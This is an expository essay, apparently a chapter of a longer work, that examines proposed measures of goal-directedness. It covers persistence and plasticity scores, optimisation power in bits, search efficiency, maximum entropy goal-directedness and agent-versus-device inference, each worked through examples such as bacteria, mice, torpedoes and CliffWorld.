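Lee and McShea start with systems that most people already accept as goal-directed and measure their persistence and plasticity. To calculate the scores, an observer needs a record of many movements and the location of the goal, but does not need to know how the system works or whether its behaviour is optimal. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, hold that the simplest forms of goal pursuit involve only persistence and plasticity. If they are right, these two scores might fully describe the goal-directedness of a bacterium or a thermostat.

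### Persistence and plasticity scores

The persistence score compares a system's moves with those of a random mover in the same place:

P = (G/N − R) ÷ (1 − R).

Here G is the number of moves that bring the system closer to its goal, N is the total number of moves, and R is the probability that a random move would bring it closer. A system scores 1 if it always moves closer and 0 if it does so as often as random moves would. On a line, R is one half and the formula becomes 2G/N − 1, so the seeker with p = 0.52 scores 0.04 on average, the drifter 0 and the avoider −0.04. Lee and McShea treat a negative score as randomness, and they do not recommend the measure for systems that flee from something.

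Including R solves the problem with using a fixed threshold of one half on a square grid. When only one of the four moves is good and the walker makes it 40 per cent of the time, R is 0.25 and the score is (0.4 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.2, which correctly places the walker above chance. In a corner where every move is good, R is 1 and the score is undefined.

The right value of R depends partly on what the observer wants to know. If a bacterium seeks both light and food, someone measuring its pursuit of food has to correct for the effect of the light, and vice versa. R may also vary from place to place, so Lee and McShea divide the space into regions and calculate a separate score for each. They do the same when only the system's ability to sense its goal varies. For example, a blindfolded person who can smell a pizza from ten metres away has no persistence at twenty metres, and averaging the two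 scores would misdescribe the person's behaviour at both distances.

The plasticity score is

Q = 1/S,

where S is the slope of a straight line, drawn through the origin, that best fits the length of the system's path against its starting distance from the goal. A perfect seeker's path is as long as its starting distance, so S and Q are both 1. If each extra unit of distance adds five units to the path, Q is 0.2.

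This is narrower than what Nagel and Sommerhoff meant by plasticity, because it measures how direct the paths are, not how many starting points the system can cope with. A torpedo that heads straight for any ship within one kilometre and ignores all others could score 1, and so could one with a range of ten kilometres.

Lee and McShea compare plasticity with perfect behaviour because the paths of a random walker vary too much in length to provide a stable baseline. But a comparison with perfection does not show whether a system does better than chance. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* uses a similar benchmark for a mouse in a branching maze with 64 end points. The mouse took 76 visits to find half of them, while a perfect explorer would need 32, so the mouse's efficiency was 32/76, or 0.42. An explorer that could jump to end points at random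 would need about 44 visits and have an efficiency of 0.73. The mouse may still do better than one walking at random, since a real mouse has to walk from one end point to the next, but checking this would require the efficiency of a random walker in the same maze.

### Bacteria in a channel and a finger on a plate

For the first demonstration, Lee and McShea used the film of *E. coli* in a channel. They measured position from 0, where the concentration of the attractant was highest, to 1,022, and kept only tracks that lasted at least two seconds. They counted a half-second move as good if it led towards 0. They divided the channel into bands 100 units wide, with a narrower one at the far end.

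Persistence was between 0.03 and 0.05 in all nine bands from 100 to 1,000, each of which contained about 24,000 to 28,000 moves. If these moves were independent, the standard error of each score would be about 0.006, so even this slight bias would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The moves of a single bacterium are probably not independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Persistence was about zero in the band with the highest concentration and 0.157 in the band with the lowest. Lee and McShea suspect a sampling problem in both cases, because the camera tended to lose bacteria that were about to leave its view.

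To measure plasticity, they chose an arbitrary goal line at position 300 and used only the bacteria that started further down the gradient and reached the line. They grouped these by starting distance and fitted a line to the groups' median path lengths. The slope was 1.401, which gives a plasticity of 0.714. With the goal line at 100, the slope was 1.994 and the plasticity 0.502. Persistence was nearly the same in the bands next to the two goal lines, at 0.029 and 0.033.

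In the second demonstration, one person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving a finger along the lines of a 17 × 9 grid. Each of the 40 runs started at the centre and ended when the finger reached the source. On average, the person first felt the heat from about 3.9 grid units away.

Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to 12 units and was highest where the person could feel the heat. It stayed above chance further out, probably because the person could see the edges of the plate and tended to move towards areas they had not yet tried. At the greatest distances, scores ranged from −0.24 to 1, but the score of 1 came from only two moves. The slope for plasticity was 5.673, which gives a score of 0.176, although the figure in the paper's discussion is 0.181.

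The grid lowers this plasticity score. If the heat source is four units across and four units up from the centre, the straight-line distance is about 5.7 units, but even a perfect searcher needs eight steps along the grid lines, so its plasticity would be about 0.71. Lee and McShea acknowledge that the plasticity score should ideally account for the structure of the space, as the persistence score does.

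They also warn against comparing the person with the bacteria because their tasks were so different.

### Are these two separate properties?

The bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity, while the person had higher persistence and low plasticity. Lee and McShea conclude that the two properties are partly independent, and that goal-directedness may therefore have several components, as some psychologists think intelligence does.

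But in a simple biased walk, persistence and plasticity are equal. A walker that steps towards its goal with probability p > 1/2 has a persistence of 2p − 1. It needs an average of 1/(2p − 1) steps per unit of distance, so its plasticity, calculated from mean path lengths, is also 2p − 1. Under this model, bacteria with a persistence of 0.04 should have a plasticity of 0.04, but their measured plasticity was 12 to 18 times as high.

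Part of the gap may come from using medians. A seeker that starts one unit from its goal arrives on its first step 52 per cent of the time, so its median path length is 1, but its mean is 25. More seriously, the calculation includes only the bacteria that reached the line. Suppose we watch walkers that start 5 or 10 units away for 20 steps, and calculate plasticity from the median path lengths of those that arrive.

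| | Persistence | Share arriving from 10 units away | Plasticity of those that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker (p = 0.52) | 0.04 | 3.9% | 0.53 |
| Drifter (p = 0.50) | 0 | 2.7% | 0.53 |
| Avoider (p = 0.48) | −0.04 | 1.8% | 0.53 |

All three walkers have the same plasticity, close to the bacteria's. Every path that arrives from 10 units away has 10 more steps towards the goal than away from it. The seeker is therefore (0.52/0.48)¹⁰, or about 2.2, times as likely as the avoider to follow each of these paths, short or long. More seekers arrive, but those that do take no shorter paths. The bias affects only the share of walkers that arrive, which the plasticity score leaves out.

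Long straight runs can widen the gap between persistence and plasticity further. A walker that chooses its direction with the same slight bias but keeps to it for ten steps at a time still has a persistence of 0.04. When it starts 10 or fewer units from the target, it can arrive within 20 steps only if its first run goes the right way, so every path we count is straight and its plasticity is 1. If we instead started it at multiples of ten units, followed every walker until it arrived and took the mean path length, plasticity would again be 0.04. Straight runs therefore raise plasticity here because of the short distances, the medians and the selection of paths. We might be able to use the recordings to work out how much each contributed, but we can't do so from the published scores.

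Lee and McShea acknowledge that only a small subset of the bacteria reached the line in time, and that short paths were more likely to be included. They argue that medians are fairly robust to outliers, and that there is "no reason to think" that the missing paths would systematically bias the slope. The results from the walkers are a reason to expect bias. The missing paths are the longest ones, and a larger share of them is missing at greater starting distances, which makes the slope too shallow. Using medians does not prevent this when 96 of every 100 paths are missing.

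The person's scores do not have this problem, because every run continued until the finger reached the source. The persistence and plasticity scores may still differ simply because the persistence scores apply to separate distances, while the plasticity score covers the whole path, including the part where the person could not yet feel any heat.

Lee and McShea also give a more convincing argument that persistence and plasticity are independent, using a thought experiment. One person zigzags towards a goal, and nearly every move brings them slightly closer. Another mostly makes small random moves, with rare bursts straight towards the goal. The first has high persistence and low plasticity, and the second has the reverse. The scores diverge because persistence counts moves and ignores how much progress each one makes. Lee and McShea suggest that a future version could weight moves by their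 direction. Weighting them by progress would give net progress divided by path length, which is nearly the same as plasticity. So the two scores can diverge, but perhaps only because persistence is a cruder measure of the same bias.

### How unlikely was the result?

Another kind of measure ignores the path and asks how unlikely such a good result would have been by chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed one in a 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. To calculate a system's optimisation power, we rank the possible outcomes from best to worst and find the share that are at least as good as the one the system achieved. The score in bits is

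−log₂(share of outcomes at least as good).

A torpedo scores 10 bits if only 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes would bring it as close to a ship or closer, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each extra bit halves that fraction.

Counting outcomes works only if they are equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post, therefore uses the probability of doing at least as well under a default distribution. This distribution describes what would happen if the system did not act or took some default action. The post defines the optimisation power of an action as the average score of its possible outcomes.

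The score depends only on how outcomes rank, so it avoids the problem of different utility scales giving different verdicts. But it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a torpedo would, by chance, miss, damage or sink a ship with equal probability. A torpedo that always damages the ship scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. One that sinks the ship half the time and otherwise misses averages 0.79 bits, so it ranks higher even if damaging the ship is almost as good as sinking it.

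### Correcting for luck

A system that acts at random also gets a positive score. Let u be the probability that chance would do at least as well as the system did. If the outcomes vary continuously and the system itself acts at random, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Its average score is therefore

∫₀¹ −log₂ u du = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits.

With fewer possible outcomes, the average is lower. It is about 1.09 bits for eight equally likely outcomes and 0.5 for two.

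A high score in a single trial can also be luck. On average, one random system in 1,024 will score at least 10 bits, so someone who tests a thousand and reports only the best has a good chance of reporting a score that high. Repeated trials make luck easier to rule out. A random system's scores have a mean and standard deviation of 1.44 bits, so its average over 100 trials has a standard error of 0.144 bits. An average of 2 bits over 100 trials would therefore be almost four standard errors above chance, while a score of 2 bits in one trial would be very weak evidence of goal-directedness.

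One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared the score to a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme by chance. A small p-value does not by itself show that something other than chance was at work. If we knew that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence that no optimiser was present, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 attempts.

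The simplest correction is to subtract the average score that chance would get. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested subtracting instead the average score that the system would get if its own behaviour were the baseline. Another proposal came from Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents. He asked how far we would have to change the default distribution to reach an expected utility at least as high as the system's. If the default probabilities are pᵢ and the changed ones are qᵢ, the size of the change is

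p₁ log₂(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log₂(p₂/q₂) + …,

and the score is the smallest change that is enough. A similar calculation gives a negative score to a system that does worse than chance. The table applies these corrections to torpedoes that can only hit or miss, when a torpedo with a random rudder would hit a quarter of the time.

| Hits | Average bits | Minus chance's average | Minus the system's own average | Garrabrant's score |
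|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.42 |
| 25% (chance) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Always | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | infinite |

All three corrections give chance a score of zero, but subtracting the system's own average also gives zero to a torpedo that never hits. Garrabrant's version avoids this problem, but it gives an infinite score to a torpedo that never misses, even if a random one would hit 90 per cent of the time. Swapping p and q in his formula would reduce the infinite score to 2 bits in the earlier example, which matches Yudkowsky's score. Subtracting chance's average gives sensible results throughout the table, but with more than two outcomes it doesn't account for how much better one outcome is than another.

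Attempts to include this information have their own problems. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a score based on the share of the utility expected by chance, measured from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This score depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome is impossible. The post says that adding an impossible and terrible outcome can make the score as low as we like. By the post's own definition, the score would instead approach Yudkowsky's original one, but it is still odd that an impossible outcome affects it. The post also discusses a proposal by John Wentworth, in which the difference in bits between two actions equals the difference in their expected utility. Doubling all the utilities then doubles the bits without changing the system's preferences.

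These difficulties have a general cause. Suppose a score is zero when a system leaves expected utility unchanged, rises whenever expected utility rises, and is an average of scores for individual outcomes. The score must then be a rescaled version of expected utility. Garrabrant's proposal avoids this result because its score is not an average of scores for individual outcomes.

Yudkowsky had already suggested another way to deal with luck, by ranking plans by their expected utility and asking how small a share of possible plans would do at least as well. A foolish plan that happens to succeed then gets no credit for its success. However, the score depends on which plans we include. If a walker's plan is simply its value of p, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the drifter scores 1 bit because half of the plans do at least as well as tossing a coin. The seeker with p = 0.52 scores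 only 1.06 bits.

None of these corrections measures how hard a result was to achieve. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first result scores far more bits. We could lower its score by choosing a default distribution in which somebody presses each button half the time, but the commenter had already argued that finding the right default distribution is essentially the whole problem.

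### The cost of a search

Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* also objected that the measure ignores the number of attempts. In a later exchange, *how to measure optimisation power*, a defender argued that the measure already accounts for resource use, because a machine that spends all its time calculating achieves nothing and scores zero. This is true only of resource use that prevents success. The measure still does not distinguish a machine that finds the right answer in ten attempts from one that needs ten million.

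*Efficiency Theory* (2011) proposed measuring this difference by dividing the resources an algorithm uses by those that brute force would need. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, apply a similar idea to living things. They define search efficiency as

K = log₁₀(τ_blind/τ_agent),

where τ_agent is the expected cost for the organism to reach its goal and τ_blind is the expected cost for a random walk under the same constraints. The cost may be time, energy or anything else that each step uses up. K is 0 for an organism that does no better than chance, 1 for one that is ten times as efficient, and 2 for one that is a hundred times as efficient.

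Using expected costs accounts for luck, as long as we average the costs before taking the logarithm. *Imitative learning as a connector of collective brains* (2014) describes simulated agents that solved a puzzle by random search. The total cost of a run closely followed an exponential distribution, so about one blind search in ten would cost a tenth of the average or less, giving that run a K of at least 1. If we calculated K for each of many blind searches and then averaged the results, blind search would score 0.25 instead of 0.

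Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate K for the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which crawls towards a chemical signal and covers 100 micrometres in about 100 seconds. They use measurements of how quickly the cells spread when moving at random to estimate that a blind search would take between 15,000 and 20,000 seconds, which makes K about 2.2 or 2.3. An alternative formula for the random walk halves the blind-search time and reduces K to about 1.9 or 2.

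Both formulas roughly describe how long a random mover takes to get 100 micrometres away in any direction. Reaching one particular spot takes longer, and on an endless line the expected time is infinite. K would then be infinite for both the seeker with p = 0.52 and a perfect seeker, so it could not be used to rank them. A wall makes K finite, but K then depends on where the wall is. For a seeker that starts 100 units from its goal, K is about 1.1 with a wall 200 units from the goal and 1.9 with a wall 1,000 units from it. The seeker almost never reaches either wall, so the difference comes from the expected time of the random mover, which does reach them.

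The choice of baseline matters even more in their second example. Barium chloride destroys the heads of planarian flatworms, but within 37 days the worms grow new heads that tolerate it. About 2,700 gene transcripts were at higher or lower levels than usual in these new heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right combination of ten of these genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ such combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new one every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, which gives a K of about 21.

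They call this baseline very conservative, partly because it limits the search to genes the worms actually adjusted. But it also assumes that a blind search must try every combination, as if only one would work. If a billion combinations worked, K would fall by about 9. If tolerance required five genes instead of ten, K would be about 8.6. That one assumption about the worm's biology changes its estimated advantage over chance by a factor of more than a hundred billion.

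Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is "only as good as the null model" and think it useful that researchers have to state their assumptions to calculate it. That is a good reason to publish the baseline with every score. Comparing the amoeba with the flatworm tells us little at present, because their values of K come from such different kinds of blind search.

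## Can it be measured by how well a goal predicts behaviour?

The scores in the previous section compare a system's movements or results with those of chance. Dennett's work suggests comparing predictions instead. He held that ascribing a goal to a system is justified when it helps us predict the system's behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) quotes his distinction between two ways of predicting. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what we know about the system's construction, while the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent.

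They compare goal-based and mechanical descriptions in three examples. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so it is easier to use Newton's laws. For a thermostat, "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A program that plays the board game Go may contain little more than a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is a short description that lets us predict a lot about its moves. This is true even if the program doesn't plan ahead.

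Dennett's criterion suits stochastic systems because a prediction can be a probability. It also allows for degrees, since assuming a goal may improve our predictions a lot or a little. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* uses this criterion to define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better we can predict a system by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by assuming it acts at random.

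### The mouse and the cheese

A mouse in the middle of a row of squares sees a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right. It goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its MEG takes four steps to calculate:

1. Draw up a causal model. It has three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes, and whether it gets the cheese. The first affects the other two, and the second affects the third.
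2. Choose a variable that may be a decision (the mouse's move), a variable that it may be aimed at (getting the cheese) and a utility function (+1 with the cheese and −1 without it).
3. For each expected utility that a mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
4. Find which of these policies best predicts the mouse's actual moves, and subtract the accuracy of a prediction that gives every move the same probability.

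The third step covers every level of success because a mouse may pursue cheese without being good at it. The mouse in the example has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Another mouse could achieve the same expected utility by always finding the cheese when it is on the left and finding it 60 per cent of the time when it is on the right, but this policy has a leftward bias unrelated to wanting cheese. Of the policies with this expected utility, the one with the highest entropy goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 on both sides. Choosing it assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and its level of success.

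Accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to what the mouse did. For the best prediction, this is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a prediction that gives each option a probability of one half, it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. These scores are in nats, the units of natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

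For a single decision, every policy in the third step gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β is called the rationality parameter. When β is 0, all the options are equally likely. As β increases, the better options become more likely, and when β is infinite, only the best have any chance of being chosen. A negative β favours the worse options. The mouse goes towards the cheese with probability e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β), which is 0.8 when β = ln 2.

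| Probability of going towards the cheese | Expected utility | β | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0008 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 0.69 |

The first row shows that MEG gives the same score for avoiding cheese as for seeking it, because the mouse is equally predictable in both cases. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that those who want to distinguish the two can make the score negative when a policy does worse than chance.

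The third row also applies to the seeker on the number line. If it starts too far from zero to reach it, and utility is the negative of its final distance, each step adds 0.0008 nats to its score. It would need about 240 steps to match the mouse's score for one decision. For a walker with a small persistence score P, MEG is about P²/2 per step, so halving the bias reduces MEG to about a quarter.

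The paper interprets MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. After 2,500 steps, the seeker's score is 2 nats, so its steps are typically about seven (e²) times as probable under the biased policy as under the random one. A low score doesn't show whether a system lacks the goal or only the ability to pursue it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by comparing an agent's performance with the best its abilities allow.

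### What the definition guarantees

Multiplying a utility function by a nonzero constant, or adding a constant to it, does not change MEG. If we double the mouse's utilities, the best value of β halves and the predictions stay the same. Earlier methods for inferring goals from behaviour, on which MEG builds, do not adjust β. With β fixed at 1, doubling the utilities from 1 and −1 to 2 and −2 would raise the score of the mouse that always finds the cheese from 0.57 to 0.68, and lower the score of the mouse that finds it 80 per cent of the time from 0.17 to −0.13.

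The score can still depend on the spacing between utilities, even when the order of the outcomes stays the same. Suppose a torpedo can miss, damage or sink a ship, and it always damages it. If these outcomes have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, no value of β gives damage a probability above one third, so the torpedo scores 0. If damage has a utility of 0.9 instead, the best prediction gives it a probability of 0.42, and the torpedo scores 0.23.

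MEG is never negative, because a random policy is always among the policies considered in the third step. Its maximum is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision. A system reaches it if it follows the only optimal policy, or the only worst one. The maximum is ln 2, or 0.69, for one choice between two options, and 6.9 for ten such choices. A high score may therefore just mean that a system made many decisions. Dividing by the maximum would make comparisons fairer, but the result would no longer measure the amount of evidence.

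A system also scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, because all policies then have the same expected utility and the most random of them is the uniform policy. This avoids a problem with defining goal-directedness as optimality, since every policy is optimal for a goal the system cannot affect.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are not fully convinced by MEG. They imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese, and point out that the highest possible score is zero, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. But zero also means that there is no evidence for the goal, which seems the right result. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They think the score may depend on whether we say that the mouse affects the outcome. But if the utility function counts only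 whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, every policy has the same expected utility, so MEG is zero however we describe the mouse's influence.

Suppose a decision affects a target only through some intermediate variables, and once we know these, knowing the decision doesn't help us predict the target. If we allow any utility function over each, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variables as towards the target. For example, the mouse on ice in Kenton and colleagues' test cannot see the cheese, which is on the right with probability 0.9. If we give the right-hand square a utility of 0.9 and the left-hand square 0.1, every policy has the same expected utility as it would with a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and 0 for missing it. Treating the square as the goal therefore predicts the mouse's choices just as well as treating the cheese as the goal.

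*Measuring Goal-Directedness* concludes that a system directed towards what happens next week must also be directed towards what happens tomorrow. This follows only if "what happens tomorrow" includes everything that connects today's decision with next week's outcome. For example, a mouse that sees the cheese and always goes to it scores 0.69 for the cheese but 0 for its own position, because it goes left as often as right. The condition fails here because the mouse's position alone does not determine whether it gets the cheese.

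### Many decisions and unknown goals

In an ordinary Markov decision process, unlike a partially observable one, the agent sees the current state. An action's value now includes what it makes possible later. To find the most random policies, the algorithm starts with the last decision and works backwards. If U is the utility at the present step, s′ the next state and a′ an action available there, the value of action a in state s is

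Q(s, a) = E[U + (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q(s′, a′))],

where E is the expected value and the sum runs over all the next actions a′. When β is large, the term after U is close to the value of the best next action. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)).

The algorithm then compares the expected utility of this policy with that of the system. It increases β if the system does better and decreases β if the system does worse, repeating this until the two utilities are equal. For the mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time, β could go from 0 to 0.6, 0.66 and 0.68, and then approach 0.69. The method finds the best β because predictive accuracy has a single peak as β varies, and its slope is the difference between the two expected utilities.

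Often we do not know which goal to test. For example, we may suspect that a program that recommends articles is trying to change its readers' preferences, but not know in which direction. MEG is then the highest score for any utility function in a chosen class. In the mouse and cheese example, there are in effect only three utility functions, because the mouse can prefer having the cheese, prefer not having it, or be indifferent. For larger problems, the algorithm represents the utility function with a neural network and adjusts both the network and β. This search can stop at a utility function that is not the best one, so it gives only a lower bound on MEG.

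An observer who has only a record of the system's moves can replace the expected value with an average over those moves. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes this estimate as unbiased, which is correct for a fixed prediction but not if we choose β to fit the same record. A mouse that moves at random ten times will usually go towards the cheese more or fewer than five times, and either result gives it a positive score. Its average score would be about 0.05 nats per move, more than 60 times the seeker's true score. With n moves, the average error is roughly 1/(2n), so distinguishing the seeker from chance takes thousands of moves. Searching over many utility functions should make the error larger.

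### CliffWorld

The paper tests both algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one extra square up. The goal square is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

In the first experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy but sometimes chose an action at random. When it did so 10 per cent of the time, it scored 2.4 nats for the true utility function and 26.1 for the best one that the network found. At 50 per cent, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 70 per cent they were 0.003 and 0.10. More randomness made the agent look less goal-directed, except that the score for the true utility function rose very slightly at 90 per cent.

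A fully optimal agent scored 37.8 for the true utility function, so making 10 per cent of its actions random removed most of its score. This is probably because, under MEG, a goal predicts that mistakes that lose a lot of utility will be rarer than those that lose little. The partly random agent was just as likely to act randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else, so a goal that includes avoiding the cliff predicts its behaviour badly. If this explanation is right, the score depends on the kind of mistakes a system makes as well as how many.

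The second experiment used optimal policies and widened the goal from one square to four.

| Goal squares | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-utility scores mostly fell as the goal widened, although the agent was optimal every time. More policies do well when the goal is easy to reach, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing that goal. The unknown-utility scores stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this well. If the network can represent the true utility function, the unknown-utility score should be at least as high as the known-utility score. In the first row it was lower, which shows why we should treat the unknown-utility scores as lower bounds.

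Rajcic and Søgaard object that a goal can always be made more specific. A mouse may want this cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now or have it for later. The last rows of the table show that MEG can favour a more specific goal when the two goals predict different behaviour. But if a mouse only finds cheese in the morning, "eat cheese" and "eat cheese before noon" predict the same moves and get the same score. Telling them apart requires observing the mouse in the afternoon. Tugby described the same underdetermination for the cat in front of the mousehole, and a more precise measure doesn't remove it.

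### Limits of the method

Calculating MEG requires the expected utility of policies that the system does not follow, so we can't just watch the system and must run those policies in its environment or in a good simulation. For a bacterium, a biologist would need to know how close it would get to food if it tumbled at other rates. The calculation may also be impractical when there are many possible states, and the CliffWorld experiments are far too small to show how serious this problem is. The score also depends on which variables the modeller includes.

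The score also depends on the circumstances in which we observe the system. Two mice may follow the same policy except for their first move, which takes them to different parts of a maze. If one part offers many choices that affect whether the mouse gets the cheese and the other offers few, their scores can be very different. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests measuring systems after deliberate changes to their environment, as Kenton and colleagues' test does. A goal that the mouse really has should keep predicting its behaviour after such a change, unlike one that only happens to fit.

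Rajcic and Søgaard add that other agents make the calculation much harder. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the number of cases to consider grows exponentially with the number of decisions. We can treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment only if the second mouse's policy stays fixed while we vary the first one's.

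They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because any score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. McGregor and colleagues likewise expect that we can generally interpret a system as an agent in many ways. Someone who accepts Dennett's criterion can agree, since that criterion was always about how useful a description is. Observers still have less freedom than "not objective" may suggest, because once two of them agree on the model and the utility function, they must both give the mouse 0.19.

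### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal only with chance. Dennett also compared the intentional stance with a mechanical description, as in the case of the stone. Orseau and colleagues make this comparison directly by calculating the probability that a system is an "agent", which optimises something, and not a "device", which just responds to its inputs. They give the two hypotheses equal probability at first and update them by Bayes' rule. The probability of "agent" is then

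P(moves | agent) ÷ [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

Their test case is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons and takes a best step with probability 1 − ε, where ε can be anything from 0 to 1. Under the device hypothesis, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. Each hypothesis covers many possibilities, and the probability it gives the triangle's moves is an average over them. A simple rule such as "at a wall, turn right" therefore does well if the triangle follows it, while a rule with many exceptions does badly.

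The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the moves under each hypothesis, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
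| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, slightly |

The triangle that took 66 steps still counted as an agent, because its route was hard to explain by simple reactions. The one that switched goals counted as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues used a version of the agent hypothesis that allows occasional goal changes. With a single goal throughout, the agent figure was 92.1, and the triangle would have counted as a device.

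The last row shows a weakness of comparing only two hypotheses. The method gives the random triangle a probability of 0.92 of being a device, but only because the agent hypothesis fits slightly worse. Giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would produce a figure of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than that of either hypothesis. MEG would give a random policy a score of zero.

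A probability also does not measure degree, because it measures how sure we are that there is a bias rather than how strong the bias is. Suppose we test the seeker on the number line against chance, starting with equal probabilities and using the correct bias. The probability that it is a seeker would typically be about 0.88 after 2,500 steps and 0.9997 after 10,000. A perfect seeker would reach 0.9997 after about 12 steps, but both probabilities approach 1 as the number of steps grows.

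The result also depends on how much we penalise complicated descriptions. Orseau and colleagues consider giving longer computer programs a lower initial probability. We can turn any agent into a device by adding a program that does its planning, so the penalty for describing an agent as a device is never greater than the length of that program. If we also penalise long computing times, but count planning time only for devices, almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily to compensate. They accept that the answer is relative to an observer, who may have limited knowledge or computing power.

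### Policies that suit many goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, do not test a particular goal. They ask whether a policy is more likely to come from choosing a goal at random and pursuing it well than from choosing actions at random. Their measure is the ratio

G = P(policy | random goal) ÷ P(policy | random actions).

Suppose a system can be in state A or state B, and at each step it can stay or switch. There are four deterministic policies. If we give each state a random reward, the best policy is either to go to A and stay there or to go to B and stay there, each with probability 1/2. If we choose the actions at random, each of the four policies has probability 1/4. The two policies that go to one state and stay there therefore have G = (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. Always staying and always switching have G = 0, because neither is best unless the two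 rewards are equal.

Larger problems have too many possible goals for this calculation. Xu and Rivera instead generate policies in both ways and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier gives a probability q that a policy came from a random goal, then G = q/(1 − q). They also use "sparse" goals, which reward only a few states or transitions, reasoning that pursuing them requires looking further ahead.

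In problems with ten states and four actions, policies that seldom stayed in the same state and kept more options open received higher scores, which agrees with earlier theoretical work on optimal policies. But when each action led to a random state, the optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so the classifier had little to detect.

The results from a simulated taxi were inconclusive. Xu and Rivera trained policies on random goals, some sparse and some not, and the classifier learned to separate the two kinds. They then changed 70 to 80 actions in other taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have made the taxi look less goal-directed, but the scores hardly changed. They report this as evidence that their classifiers may not generalise properly.

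They also tried the idea on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies to predict every token (a word or part of a word) in worked answers to mathematics problems, and others to predict only one or ten random tokens per answer. A classifier could tell these copies apart from their internal activity, even when the models had trained on a different set of problems. This shows that the classifier can detect how much feedback a model received in training, but it doesn't show whether models that receive less feedback are more goal-directed.

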